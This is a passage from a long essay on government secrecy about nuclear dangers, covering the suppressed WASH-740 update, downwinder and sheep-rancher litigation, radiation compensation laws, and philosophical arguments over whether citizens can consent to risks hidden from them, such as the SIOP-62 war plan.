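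The commissioners agreed to publish nothing. On 18 June 1965 their chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent Congress a two-page letter that he had first cleared with Holifield. In it he described a major accident as very unlikely but wrote that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the update. When David Pesonen, an opponent of a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey told him that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." This was true only in that the drafts were unfinished. Congress extended the insurance for ten years. The Commission released the papers in 1973, when critics demanded them under FOIA.

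The commissioners mainly feared that opponents, especially the coal industry, would quote the worst case and ignore how unlikely it was. They had some reason for this, since people had often quoted the 1957 figures out of context. But they let the nuclear industry see the drafts while withholding them from the people who would have lived near the reactors.

Walker thinks that withholding the update deprived engineers of no vital new insight into reactor safety, since it relied on the same thin data as the original and mostly confirmed that larger reactors could do more harm. Daniel Ford's *The cult of the atom* is more critical of the Commission as a whole, and describes senior officials suppressing alarming reports and pressing the people who wrote them to keep quiet. Ford was a prominent critic of the industry, but he worked from internal papers that he and his colleagues had obtained through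 hundreds of FOIA requests. The two accounts are compatible, because engineers inside the Commission could learn from a secret study while everyone else lost the chance to argue about where reactors should go and who should pay. The $560 million of insurance would have covered about 3 percent of the damage in the unpublished estimate, and Congress renewed it without a public figure for the rest.

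### How a secret organisation can learn

Secrecy may harm safety less than these cases suggest if insiders can learn from accidents without telling the public. The best evidence comes from the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 men aboard. The Navy kept most of its inquiry secret for decades, but within months it set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding and ensure that a flooded submarine could surface. The Navy had lost 16 submarines in accidents between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not completed the programme's safety work.

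SUBSAFE works because the Navy gives the relevant facts to everyone who designs, builds or repairs the critical parts. Workers must keep written proof that each part meets the standard, and inspectors who aren't responsible for the schedule can refuse to certify a boat. New staff study the loss of the *Thresher*. The RBMK designers also sent their 1983 finding to the plants, but nobody there or in Moscow had both the independence and the authority to stop the reactors until the rods were fixed.

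The Navy also had stronger reasons to act on safety than many secret programmes do, because its own sailors faced the danger, a lost submarine was impossible to overlook, and safer submarines were better weapons. An agency has weaker reasons to act when the victims would be outsiders, or when a safety finding threatens its main purpose, as the WASH-740 update threatened the growth of nuclear power. Even the Navy put off part of the *Scorpion*'s safety work because it wanted the submarine at sea.

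Learning from accidents in secret also requires giving access to the people who can understand what went wrong. The foreign analysts who worked out the effect of Chernobyl's control rods had no clearance or official role, and no Soviet official would have thought to put them on a distribution list.

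## Disclosure, compensation and apology decades later

Most people harmed by nuclear programmes learned the facts late, if they learned them at all. In the United States, many of the files on the Nevada tests became public in 1979, when Congress and the health department investigated low-level radiation. By then the oldest injuries were 28 years old. The victims used what they learned to sue for damages, and when that failed they asked Congress for compensation.

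### The sheep case

The Utah ranchers whose sheep died in the spring of 1953 sued the government in 1955 and lost the following year. Judge A. Sherman Christensen thought the Atomic Energy Commission had been negligent, since nobody had warned the herders or checked where the flocks were. But the ranchers also had to show that fallout had injured the animals, and the government's experts testified that this was impossible. The ranchers' lawyer alleged a cover-up. Christensen found that hard to believe, because the same fallout would have endangered people, and he didn't think scientists would mislead a court about that.

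After the 1979 hearings the ranchers went back to the same judge, and this time he ruled that the government had committed fraud on his court. The findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Bulloch v. United States* (1982) put the losses at 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs, out of 11,710 sheep grazing in the area. They also describe how the government won the first trial:

- Scientists at Hanford had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. In one group, four of nine lambs were stillborn and the rest weighed about half as much as normal. A government veterinarian had described much the same thing in Utah. The government's witnesses never discussed these results, although a report they submitted cited them in a footnote.
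- Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped prepare the defence, sent a "model letter" to a colleague who had blamed radiation. It withdrew that opinion, and the colleague signed it with minor changes.
- The ranchers asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with its report. The government replied that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees". Christensen called this evasive and untrue.

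Christensen found no broad conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. He thought the officials had wanted to keep lawsuits from interfering with nuclear testing. He ordered a new trial but did not decide whether fallout had killed the sheep, and experts were still arguing about the doses in 1982.

The new trial never happened because the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the judge's order by five votes to two in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985). The majority held that the ranchers had had access to all the important information in 1956, since their lawyers had the veterinarians' original reports and could have followed the footnote to the Hanford data. The majority also accepted the experts' view that the two groups of sheep were different, because the Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not.

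The point about the veterinarians' reports is good, but the footnote is less convincing, and Judge Monroe McKay attacked it in his dissent. He argued that the court should ask whether the government had tried to make the information harder to find, even if a more diligent lawyer would have found it. He also objected that his colleagues were overruling the only judge who had watched the witnesses at both trials.

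The delay had also damaged the case. Two of the veterinarians had died, the court had routinely destroyed the shorthand notes of the first trial, and the carcasses were long gone. The majority held the 25-year wait against the ranchers, who had suspected a cover-up from the start but had little evidence of one until the hearings. Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States* quotes the rancher McRae Bulloch, who later asked of the officials, "why didn't they warn us ahead of time?"

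### Why the downwinders lost

In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs sued the government over cancer, citing some 500 deaths and injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 representative claims and in May 1984 ruled for the plaintiffs in ten. According to Time, he concluded that the government had not deliberately exposed civilians but that officials had been negligent, for example in deciding not to test milk because they didn't want to alarm the public.

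The appeals court reversed this in 1987 without deciding whether fallout had caused anyone's cancer. People can't sue the US federal government unless it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries caused by careless employees, but it excludes any "discretionary function", roughly a choice that calls for a policy judgement. The exclusion applies even if the official abused that discretion.

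In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reasoned that Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect public health but had let it decide how, so the Commission was making policy when it wrote safety and information plans for its tests. The officers at the test site followed those plans, and nobody could point to a measurement or warning that the plans specifically required and the officers had omitted. The government was therefore immune from suit over both the plans and the conduct of anyone who followed them.

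Jenkins had avoided this result by treating decisions at the test site as operations, not policy. Weeks after he ruled, the Supreme Court rejected that kind of distinction in a case about aircraft inspections. The appeals court agreed that the government could probably have made better plans, but said this was not enough to make it liable. According to the LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Uranium miners who said federal agencies had failed to warn them of known dangers had already lost on the same ground in ELR's *Begay v. United States* (1985).

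The immunity can reasonably be defended on the grounds that elected officials decided to test bombs during the Cold War, and a judge thirty years later is badly placed to say how they should have weighed safety against national defence. But the rule gives agencies a strange incentive not to adopt a specific duty to warn a town, since they can be sued if they adopt one and their staff forget to carry it out. The court also considered it irrelevant whether the failure to warn was deliberate or an oversight.

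McKay, who had dissented in the sheep case, voted with the majority this time because he thought the Supreme Court had left him no choice. He wrote that two hundred years after Americans threw out George III, the rule that "the king can do no wrong" still prevailed in all but trivial matters, so only Congress could help the victims.

### Payment without proof

Before the *Allen* trial, the members of a federal task force all agreed that fallout had probably killed or sickened a small number of people, and that the government ought to take responsibility for them. According to the journalist Susan Stranaham, the White House soon broke up the group, and the government prepared to fight the case instead of settling.

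Congress finally passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, *Public Law 101-426* (1990), in October 1990. The act apologized on behalf of the nation to people exposed to radiation and offered them "partial restitution" for burdens they had borne for everyone. It also acknowledged that they had not chosen the added risk.

Claimants need to show that they lived or worked in a listed place for a listed period and later developed a listed disease. They don't have to prove that radiation caused it. This was the Act's most important improvement on a lawsuit, because doctors usually can't tell a cancer caused by fallout from the same cancer with another cause. It also makes eligibility somewhat arbitrary. The Act covers people whose cancers had nothing to do with the tests and excludes people who lived just over a county line.

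The original line left out a lot of people. Downwinders could claim $50,000 if they had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada or Arizona, but residents of New Mexico who lived near the Trinity test got nothing. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to extend and expand the programme. The House had still not voted by that December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *RECA Fact Sheet* (2024), and the programme had stopped taking claims in June. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large budget law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) sets out who now qualifies:

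- Downwinders with certain cancers receive $100,000. They must have spent time, usually at least a year, in Utah, Idaho, New Mexico or parts of Nevada and Arizona during the period of atmospheric testing.
- People who took part in an atmospheric test and developed one of those cancers also receive $100,000.
- Uranium workers with lung cancer or certain other lung and kidney diseases receive $100,000. The law now covers work up to the end of 1990.
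- People with certain cancers who lived for two years near listed Manhattan Project waste sites in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky or Alaska receive at least $50,000. If they have died, their survivors receive $25,000.

Between 1990 and 24 August 2026, the government approved 51,994 claims, worth about $3.4 billion, and denied 14,522. Test participants had the highest denial rate, at about four in ten decided claims. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November that awards to newly eligible people had passed $1 billion. It had received more than 67,000 claims since July 2025 and approved more than 14,000. Nearly 50,000 were pending in October, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026). The deadline for new claims is the end of 2027.

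These payments are not adjusted for inflation. The $50,000 that Congress offered in 1990 is equivalent to roughly $120,000 today, so doubling the payment has not quite restored its original value. A New Mexican who was 20 when the Trinity bomb exploded would have been about 100 when the state's downwinders became eligible.

### The openness initiative and the apology

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, began what she called an openness initiative. Her department revealed 204 underground nuclear tests that it had never announced, published figures on plutonium production, and acknowledged radiation experiments on people. The end of the Cold War made these disclosures much easier, but no court had ordered them, and officials who inherit embarrassing files usually don't release them.

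The inquiry into human experiments followed, and Clinton received its report on 3 October 1995. In *Remarks by President William J. Clinton* (Clinton, 1995), he thanked O'Leary and said perhaps no energy secretary had done as much. He apologized for the experiments and promised his administration would "no longer hide the truth from our citizens" (White House, 1995). Television that day was covering the acquittal of O. J. Simpson, and few of the soldiers who had taken part in nuclear tests seem to have heard Clinton's apology. Many of them had sworn never to discuss the tests, even with a doctor.

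The promise was only partly kept. Physics Today pointed out that in its first two years the administration classified more documents than it declassified. The inquiry had asked agencies to keep a permanent list of the records they destroyed. According to the Department of Energy's *Openness in Government*, the administration thought this impractical and agreed only to permanently keep records of classified experiments on people. In 1998 Congress, worried that nuclear secrets were being released among old papers, ordered extra checks that slowed releases.

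### Iodine in the milk

A law passed in January 1983 required the health department to estimate how much iodine-131 Americans had received from the Nevada tests. The National Cancer Institute published the estimate in 1997. The average thyroid dose was about 2 rads (an older unit of radiation dose, roughly equal to a rem here), and young children who drank milk typically received several times more.

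The Institute first estimated that this would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra thyroid cancers, most of them survivable, over the lifetimes of the people exposed. One of its scientists later calculated a range of 11,300 to 212,000, with a central estimate of 49,000. The ranges are wide because researchers had to reconstruct where rain had fallen, what cows had eaten and how much milk children had drunk, and were unsure how much cancer a given dose causes.

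The study also showed that the 1990 compensation map matched the fallout poorly. The counties with the highest average doses were in Idaho and Montana, hundreds of miles from the test site. The compensation programme has covered Idaho since 2025, but Montana's downwinders still don't qualify.

The study was not classified, but it was published years after most of the scientific work was finished. Senators criticized the Institute for the delay, which may have been due more to slow management than to a wish to hide the result. The reason made little difference to the people affected. By 1997 the children who had drunk the milk were middle-aged. Two years later an expert panel advised against screening everyone for thyroid cancer, because it would lead to many unnecessary operations and might not save lives.

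### French Polynesia and the British veterans

France exploded 193 nuclear devices in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, 46 of them in the atmosphere. Its defence ministry published dose estimates in 2006, and in 2010 parliament passed a compensation law that presumed radiation had caused a claimant's cancer. But the law let the state refuse anyone for whom it judged the risk "negligible", and officials rejected nearly all the early claims. Parliament removed that exception in 2017, then introduced a dose threshold of one millisievert a year.

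Because of the threshold, claims depended on the official dose estimates. In 2021 the Moruroa Files, an investigation based on declassified papers, recalculated those estimates and concluded that about 110,000 people might have received doses above the threshold, far more than the state had acknowledged. That summer President Macron said France owed Polynesia a "debt", but he did not apologize. In June 2025 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that France ask for forgiveness, abolish the threshold and open more of its archives. Abolishing the threshold makes sense if the measurements are poor, since otherwise islanders lose their claims because of gaps in records the state was supposed to keep.

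British veterans are still arguing over whether such records exist. More than 20,000 British servicemen took part in nuclear tests in Australia and the Pacific from 1952. Over a thousand veterans and relatives later sued, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled by four to three that the leading claims had been filed too late. The majority also doubted that the veterans could prove radiation had made them ill. In 2022 the government announced a medal for the veterans.

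Many veterans remember medical staff taking blood and urine samples during the tests, and say the results are missing from their files. The Ministry of Defence has denied withholding medical records. But a 1958 document about irregularities in the blood of a pilot who had flown through mushroom clouds shows that officials were monitoring at least some of the men. The veterans can't tell whether somebody hid the missing results, lost them or threw them away. They were still campaigning for their records in 2026.

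The table counts years from the first exposure in each case.

| Event | Main disclosure | Redress | Years to disclosure | Years to redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections, from 1945 | Newspaper investigation, 1993 | Presidential apology, 1995; later payments to some families | 48 | 50 |
| Nevada fallout, from 1951 | Files released for hearings, 1979 | Compensation Act, 1990 | 28 | 39 |
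| Iodine-131 across the United States, from 1951 | National Cancer Institute study, 1997 | No nationwide scheme | 46 | None |
| Utah sheep deaths, 1953 | Files released for hearings, 1979 | Ranchers lost on appeal, 1985 | 26 | None |
| British tests, from 1952 | Still incomplete | Medal, 2022 | Not settled | 70 |
| French tests in Polynesia, from 1966 | Official dose estimates, 2006 | Compensation law, 2010 | 40 | 44 |

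### What late disclosure can restore

Late disclosure did some good. Families received money they could not have won in court. People whom officials had dismissed as ignorant or hysterical learned that some scientists inside the programme had shared their fears. Public apologies probably made it harder for later officials to defend secret experiments on people.

But a payment in 1990 could not give a family in St. George the chance to leave town before the May 1953 test, or to keep their children off fresh milk afterwards. It also could not give voters the information they lacked in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost the presidential election easily to Eisenhower. If Americans had known more about the fallout, they might well have voted the same way, since many feared the Soviet Union more than the tests, but they would have been choosing to accept the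 risk.

Defenders of the American system can argue that it eventually worked, because reporters and congressional committees uncovered the facts, a president opened the files, and Congress paid compensation. By contrast, the secret clinic in Semipalatinsk kept its false name until the Soviet Union was collapsing.

This is a good argument for preferring a democracy with a free press to a dictatorship, but a much weaker defence of keeping people ignorant of a danger. Nobody can count the cases that stayed secret. Disclosure also came too late to deter anyone. An official in 1953 who expected the truth to emerge in 1979 had little reason to worry, and taxpayers, not officials, eventually paid the compensation.

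Even full disclosure is limited to what officials recorded at the time. In the *Allen* case, Jenkins found that the Commission had made no concerted effort to measure the radioactive material inside the bodies of people living near the test site. As a result, those people still couldn't find out their own doses when the government opened its files.

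## Whether citizens can consent to risks they are not told about

When Congress compensated the downwinders in 1990, it acknowledged that they had not chosen the risk. The government could have argued that they, like other Americans, had chosen it by electing the people who ordered the tests. Citizens rarely consent individually to what a state does. They pay for wars they opposed and live beside airports they voted against, and democracies treat them as bound by these decisions because they had a fair say. It is less clear that they had a fair say if officials hid how dangerous the policy was.

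The American nuclear war plan of the early 1960s is a hard case because both main parties supported the policy behind it and officials had serious military reasons to keep much of it secret.

### The plan and its death toll

In 1960 American planners combined the armed services' nuclear war plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62. It had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, according to an official history that Burr (2007) published in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*.

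Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a consultant to the Defense Department in 1961. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls drafting a question that spring, which the White House sent in President Kennedy's name to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. It asked how many people the US plan for nuclear war would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg expected the Chiefs to have no answer, but they replied within about a week with a graph marked "For the President's Eyes Only". It showed 275 million deaths at the start and 325 million after six months.

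A second reply added roughly 100 million deaths in eastern Europe. Fallout might kill another 100 million people in western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. The total was about 600 million, excluding deaths from Soviet weapons.

A Joint Chiefs' report from June 1961 gives lower figures than Ellsberg's, predicting about 108 million Soviet deaths, 104 million Chinese and 2.6 million Polish, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The two sets of figures differ even for the first hours, and Ellsberg was writing almost fifty years later. But by either account the plan would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and the public did not see these estimates at the time.

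In July 1961 Kennedy heard in a secret briefing that a Soviet surprise attack in 1963 might kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) published excerpts for the first time.

American voters could learn roughly how much danger nuclear war posed to them. They knew that their country had a huge nuclear arsenal, and Secretary of State Dulles had publicly threatened "massive" retaliation in 1954. In 1959 Chet Holifield's subcommittee held open hearings on nuclear war and published an estimate that one hypothetical attack would kill about 50 million Americans.

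Citizens knew much less about what their own side would do. The US nuclear war plan called for attacks on China's cities even if China had no part in the war. Ellsberg says officials rarely made clear that the United States might strike first if Soviet troops attacked western Europe with non-nuclear weapons. He also discovered that in 1958 Eisenhower had secretly authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in a crisis if they lost contact with Washington, whose link to Hawaii failed about once a day.

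### What would count as consent

A patient gives individual informed consent to an operation by learning its main risks and agreeing to it. If the patient refuses, the operation doesn't go ahead. A state can't require this kind of consent from every citizen for its defence, because any one objector could then disarm the country.

Democratic consent is collective and binds the outvoted minority too. Citizens consent to a policy when they choose the people who make it, under rules that give each citizen an equal say, can learn enough about the policy to judge it, and can remove those people if they object. Chinen (2009) points out in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* that any system of agreement has a similar rule about information, under which people haven't really assented if someone wrongly withheld what they needed to know.

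Voting for a government is not enough to count as consent to the risks it keeps secret. Someone who chose Kennedy in 1960 because of his views on civil rights authorized him to govern, but didn't agree to everything the Pentagon kept secret. For a vote to count as consent, voters also need some opportunity to find out what the government is doing.

Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked, is weaker still. Surgeons can reasonably rely on it to treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but not to operate on someone in the waiting room who could answer for herself. Officials who say that the public would have approved of a secret policy could usually have asked the public.

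### The argument against secrecy

The democratic case against hiding grave risks has three premises:

1. Officials have authority over citizens only if citizens can judge them and remove them.
2. Citizens can't judge officials without knowing what those officials impose on them or do in their name.
3. Secrecy about a grave risk prevents citizens from knowing this.

If all three are true, a government has no democratic authority to impose a grave risk that it keeps secret.

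Almost everyone who believes in democracy agrees that citizens must be able to remove officials, but a government can meet this requirement in some areas and not in others. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren calls democracies with nuclear weapons "restricted" because citizens don't have democratic control over one part of what the state does. On this view, officials who hide a risk lose authority over that risk, but the government's other decisions still bind people.

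Citizens do not need to know everything about what officials impose on them. The nuclear war plan SIOP-62 seems to have been essentially a set of timing sheets for when each bomber and missile should reach its target. A voter can judge the plan without knowing when a particular bomber would reach Minsk, but would find it much harder to judge without knowing, even to within a few hundred million, how many people it would kill.

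Voters can sometimes judge a secret policy by its results. In April 1961 the secret American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs, and the public learned of it within days. But a nuclear war might leave no functioning electorate, and the people of southern Utah had to wait 26 years for the files on the fallout there.

Secrecy keeps citizens ignorant of a risk only if they can't work it out some other way. Americans in 1961 could make a fair guess at how many of them a nuclear war would kill, but they had no basis for guessing that commanders in the Pacific could start one without the president. The argument is therefore strong against hiding facts that outsiders can't estimate and that would change a reasonable voter's judgement, but it doesn't show that every secret about a dangerous technology is undemocratic.

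### Could officials have said it openly?

Philosophers have proposed a different test, the publicity principle, which asks whether officials could state a policy openly to the people it affects. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in 1795. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its "maxim", the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public.

Kant's test doesn't rule out all secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a state planning a surprise operation against a local mafia. The state can't announce the date, but it could openly defend a policy of surprise raids. Passing the test also doesn't make a policy right, because a dictator whom nobody can resist could announce almost anything and still carry it out.

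Whether a policy passes the publicity test depends heavily on how one describes it. "We will answer aggression with overwhelming force" passes easily, since a threat can't deter an enemy who hasn't heard it, but "We will destroy China's cities over a war in Berlin" does not. The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a policy. If the Soviet air force would use published flight routes to shoot down American bombers, that has no bearing on whether the plan is just. But if voters and allies would have had good moral reasons to stop supporting the plan once they understood it, secrecy avoided a fair objection. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower, who approved the plan, said that it frightened the devil out of him.

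Writing about legislatures around 1791, the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued that making government business public keeps officials honest, because people with power are always tempted to abuse it. He allowed exceptions, including one for information that would help an enemy. He rejected the claim that the public is too ignorant to judge, because the people who made it also wanted to keep the public ignorant. American officials later did much the same when they said people misunderstood radiation and then declined to explain it.

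In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls applied a publicity condition to a society's basic principles, under which everyone should be able to know and accept them, knowing that everyone else does too. A list of nuclear targets is not a basic principle, so Rawls's condition doesn't forbid hiding it. A rule about who may start a nuclear war is much closer to one, which makes Eisenhower's secret instructions to his commanders harder to defend.

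Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian, took the opposite view. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. Lying, for example, may sometimes do good, but if people heard that it was permissible, too many would lie. He added that the belief that secrecy can make an action right should itself stay fairly secret.

An official in 1961 could have used Sidgwick's reasoning to justify hiding the death toll. The official might say that deterrence was preventing a war and that a frightened public would have forced the government to abandon it. If that was true, disclosure might have been disastrous. But the official would have had to be right about both deterrence and the public, with nobody outside able to correct a mistake. There was already some evidence that the public was steadier than the official assumed. The British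 government admitted in 1957 that it could not protect the country from a nuclear attack, and voters re-elected it two years later.

### Debating secrets without revealing them

The political theorist Dennis Thompson saw that democracies face a dilemma even when their officials are honest. Citizens should be able to judge a policy, but with some policies, as he wrote in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Before Pearl Harbor, for instance, the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic codes. If they had published the messages so that voters could assess the danger, Japan would have changed the codes and the Americans would have lost their source. Citizens may well want their government to read such messages, yet they can't check how well it does this.

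Thompson's answer was second-order publicity, in which citizens and their representatives openly debate which kinds of secrets officials may keep, for how long and under whose supervision, without learning the secrets themselves.

In 1961, Congress could have debated separately whether officials should be allowed to hide the targets in nuclear war plans, the expected death toll, and the list of people who could order an attack. It would not have had to reveal the death toll to discuss whether to publish it. Most people would probably have agreed to hide the targets, but officials would have had more trouble explaining why they couldn't publish even a rough estimate of the deaths.

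Even after such a debate, people may not realize what they have agreed to. Someone who imagines ten million deaths may let officials hide "casualty estimates", but might object if they knew the estimate was six hundred million. In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann proposes that officials justify each decision to conceal something to at least one reviewer outside their organization. A reviewer could warn the public that a category of secrets contained something they would not expect. But reviewers of secrets also work in secret, and the political theorist Rahul Sagar has asked who will check them.

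Officials may also skip the debate and say that secrecy was necessary. An essay on the Blog of the APA (2026) points out that even necessary secrecy shuts citizens out of decisions they are supposed to help make.

### Authorizing what one cannot see

The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that the right to know itself allows some secrecy. People who accept a general right to government information can still disagree about whether it covers spies' reports, diplomats' cables or a minister's medical records. In a democracy the legislature has to decide, and its law also defines what citizens may not see, as the Freedom of Information Act does with its nine exemptions. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, likewise argues that representation, liberty and equality justify both openness and some secrecy.

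Mokrosinska's next argument starts from the idea, common among philosophers, that political authority is "content-independent", which means that citizens must obey a law because the legislature properly passed it, even if they think it mistaken. She infers that citizens authorize the power to make decisions within certain limits, and don't have to authorize each decision. If so, they can authorize decisions whose details officials hide from them. She adds that the decisions must stay within limits that citizens have set, and that someone must be able to hold officials to account, through an oversight committee or later disclosure.

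This is a better defence of secrecy than an appeal to the state's privacy, which Mokrosinska (2018) rejects in *Why states have no right to privacy* because it would put officials' decisions beyond accountability. But it has a gap. Citizens who dislike a tax law can campaign to repeal it, and those who have never read it can rely on newspapers and the opposition to complain. Neither can happen if the law is secret. The defence then depends entirely on the arrangements for accountability, and later disclosure did little for the voters of 1960. In 1987 a journal printed the text of *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for Kennedy. The casualty estimates of June 1961 came out in 2011, when the youngest voters of 1960 were about 72.

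Mokrosinska limits her argument to shallow secrets. An official who marks a document "classified" is telling citizens to leave it alone, and they can comply or protest. But they can't comply with an instruction they have never heard, so the restriction on a deep secret has no authority over them. They also can't have authorized a secret they didn't know existed.

A defender of deep secrets could reply that citizens can approve a whole category of secrets in advance. For example, American rules openly allow agencies to refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. This reply works for kinds of secrets that the public has thought about. It doesn't justify Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, because Americans generally assumed that only the president could order a nuclear attack, and no public rule contradicted that. Revealing the instructions might have helped deterrence by showing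 Moscow that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, though it would also have alarmed the allies.

### Rule by experts and rule by one person

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, took seriously the objection that hiding the facts about nuclear weapons does little harm if ordinary citizens can't judge such weapons anyway. He had written in 1953 that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he examined "guardianship", Plato's alternative to democracy, in which a specially qualified few rule. He thought nuclear weapons were probably the strongest case for it, because hardly any other policy is as complex or could harm as many people.

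In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book and given in Chile under a military dictatorship, Dahl (1985) argued that the case for guardianship fails even for nuclear weapons. Guardians would need moral understanding and devotion to the public good as well as technical knowledge, and weapons experts have no special claim to the first two. He imagined a choice between two strategies. One has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, virtually every American dies. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but if it fails, perhaps a quarter of the population dies. A physicist or a general can help estimate the odds, but knows no better than anyone else which strategy to choose.

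Even the experts disagreed about SIOP-62. George Kistiakowsky, who had coordinated the 1945 study of radiation deaths and was now Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the plan was excessively destructive, and so did Army and Navy leaders. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning staff, was not persuaded and went ahead. The public heard nothing about the disagreement.

Dahl did not object to citizens delegating decisions to experts, provided they could take the power back. Under guardianship they give it up for good, and their only remedy is revolution. Secrecy makes delegation more like guardianship, because citizens who don't know that an admiral can start a nuclear war have no reason to demand that power back.

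Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, wants to abolish nuclear weapons and thinks better information would not solve the problem. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argues that the weapons are "out-of-ratio", meaning they let a very few people kill a very large number. The Constitution requires both Congress and the citizenry to test a decision to go to war, but a president can launch missiles without either. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she says Americans had to "get rid of nuclear weapons or get rid of Congress and the citizens", and chose the second. A reviewer in Business Standard found her argument about consent "legally interesting but highly abstract".

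Dahl's view implies that publishing the death toll would have given citizens some power over the plan, while Scarry's implies that they would have known more but still had no power over it. Van Buuren distinguishes obstacles to democratic control that come from the weapons themselves, such as the impossibility of calling back a missile, from those that come from choices about strategy, including most of the secrecy and the concentration of power in one person. Presidents need to decide within minutes only if they want to retaliate before enemy missiles land. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet attack on Europe.

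This matters for SIOP-62 because, according to Ellsberg, the Joint Chiefs thought a nuclear war would most likely begin with an American first strike, after conventional fighting had escalated. In that scenario, there might well have been time to consult some members of Congress.

### What the voters of 1960 agreed to

Kennedy and his opponent, Richard Nixon, both supported nuclear deterrence, and Congress paid for the weapons. Van Buuren accepts that approving defence budgets shows consent to having an arsenal, but denies that it shows consent to any particular use. She adds that deterrence makes it hard for voters to know what they are choosing, because a candidate who would never launch the missiles has to sound just like one who would, or the threat is not credible. Voters who wanted to threaten nuclear war but never fight one therefore had no way to vote for that policy.

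Kennedy could not have told voters the plan's death toll before the election, because the White House still had to ask for it the following spring. Voters could hardly have authorized him to accept a figure that neither he nor they had seen.

Americans who backed deterrence knew that their government was threatening the Soviet Union with devastation, and that millions of Americans might die if the threat failed. It is fair to say that they consented to that danger, or at least had a reasonable chance to reject it. But they did not consent to destroying China's cities regardless of what China had done, to killing perhaps 100 million people in neutral countries, or to letting commanders start a nuclear war on their own. Many might have agreed to all of it out of fear of the Soviet Union, but their government never gave them the chance to decide.

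Publishing the whole plan would have been foolish. An Arms Control Association review of Ellsberg's later book quotes the view that any nation would be "less than smart to publish such a strategy", and an enemy could have used the targets and timings. But publishing a rough total of the expected deaths would have given Soviet generals little information that they couldn't work out from the size of the American arsenal.

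The estimate would have caused more trouble among America's allies. They would have learned that fallout from American bombs might kill up to 100 million people in western Europe, who had no vote in American elections. Under the present classification rules, officials could count the resulting quarrel as damage to foreign relations. But west Europeans needed that figure to decide whether they wanted American nuclear protection.

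## Whether the threat of catastrophe justifies secrecy

Publishing a rough death toll for the American war plan would mainly have upset the allies, but other disclosures could get people killed. Under the argument from necessity, a government can accept the whole democratic case for openness and still refuse to tell citizens about a danger if telling them might cause a disaster, because it must first keep them alive.

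### Survival first

The best-known recent version comes from the American national security writer Gabriel Schoenfeld. In *Secrecy in Our Open Society*, testimony to a committee of Congress, Schoenfeld (2010) agreed that self-government depends on openness and that officials classify far too much. But he called self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance" and said secrecy is often a matter of survival, since a conquered people can't hold anyone to account.

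His book *Necessary Secrets* applies this to the Manhattan Project. As Mokrosinska explains in *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), he argues that American democracy needed the project to survive, and that this benefit made up for keeping it secret from the public.

Schoenfeld also answers the objection that the public never agreed to such secrets. He thinks the public has a "right not to know", which Americans use when they let their government keep military secrets, because their enemies will learn anything the public learns. *Two Models of Self-Rule* offers a philosophical version of this argument, in which people can govern themselves by entrusting some decisions to others, especially in national security. The argument works well enough for the names of spies but badly for the Manhattan Project, since nobody can choose to stay uninformed about something they have never heard of.

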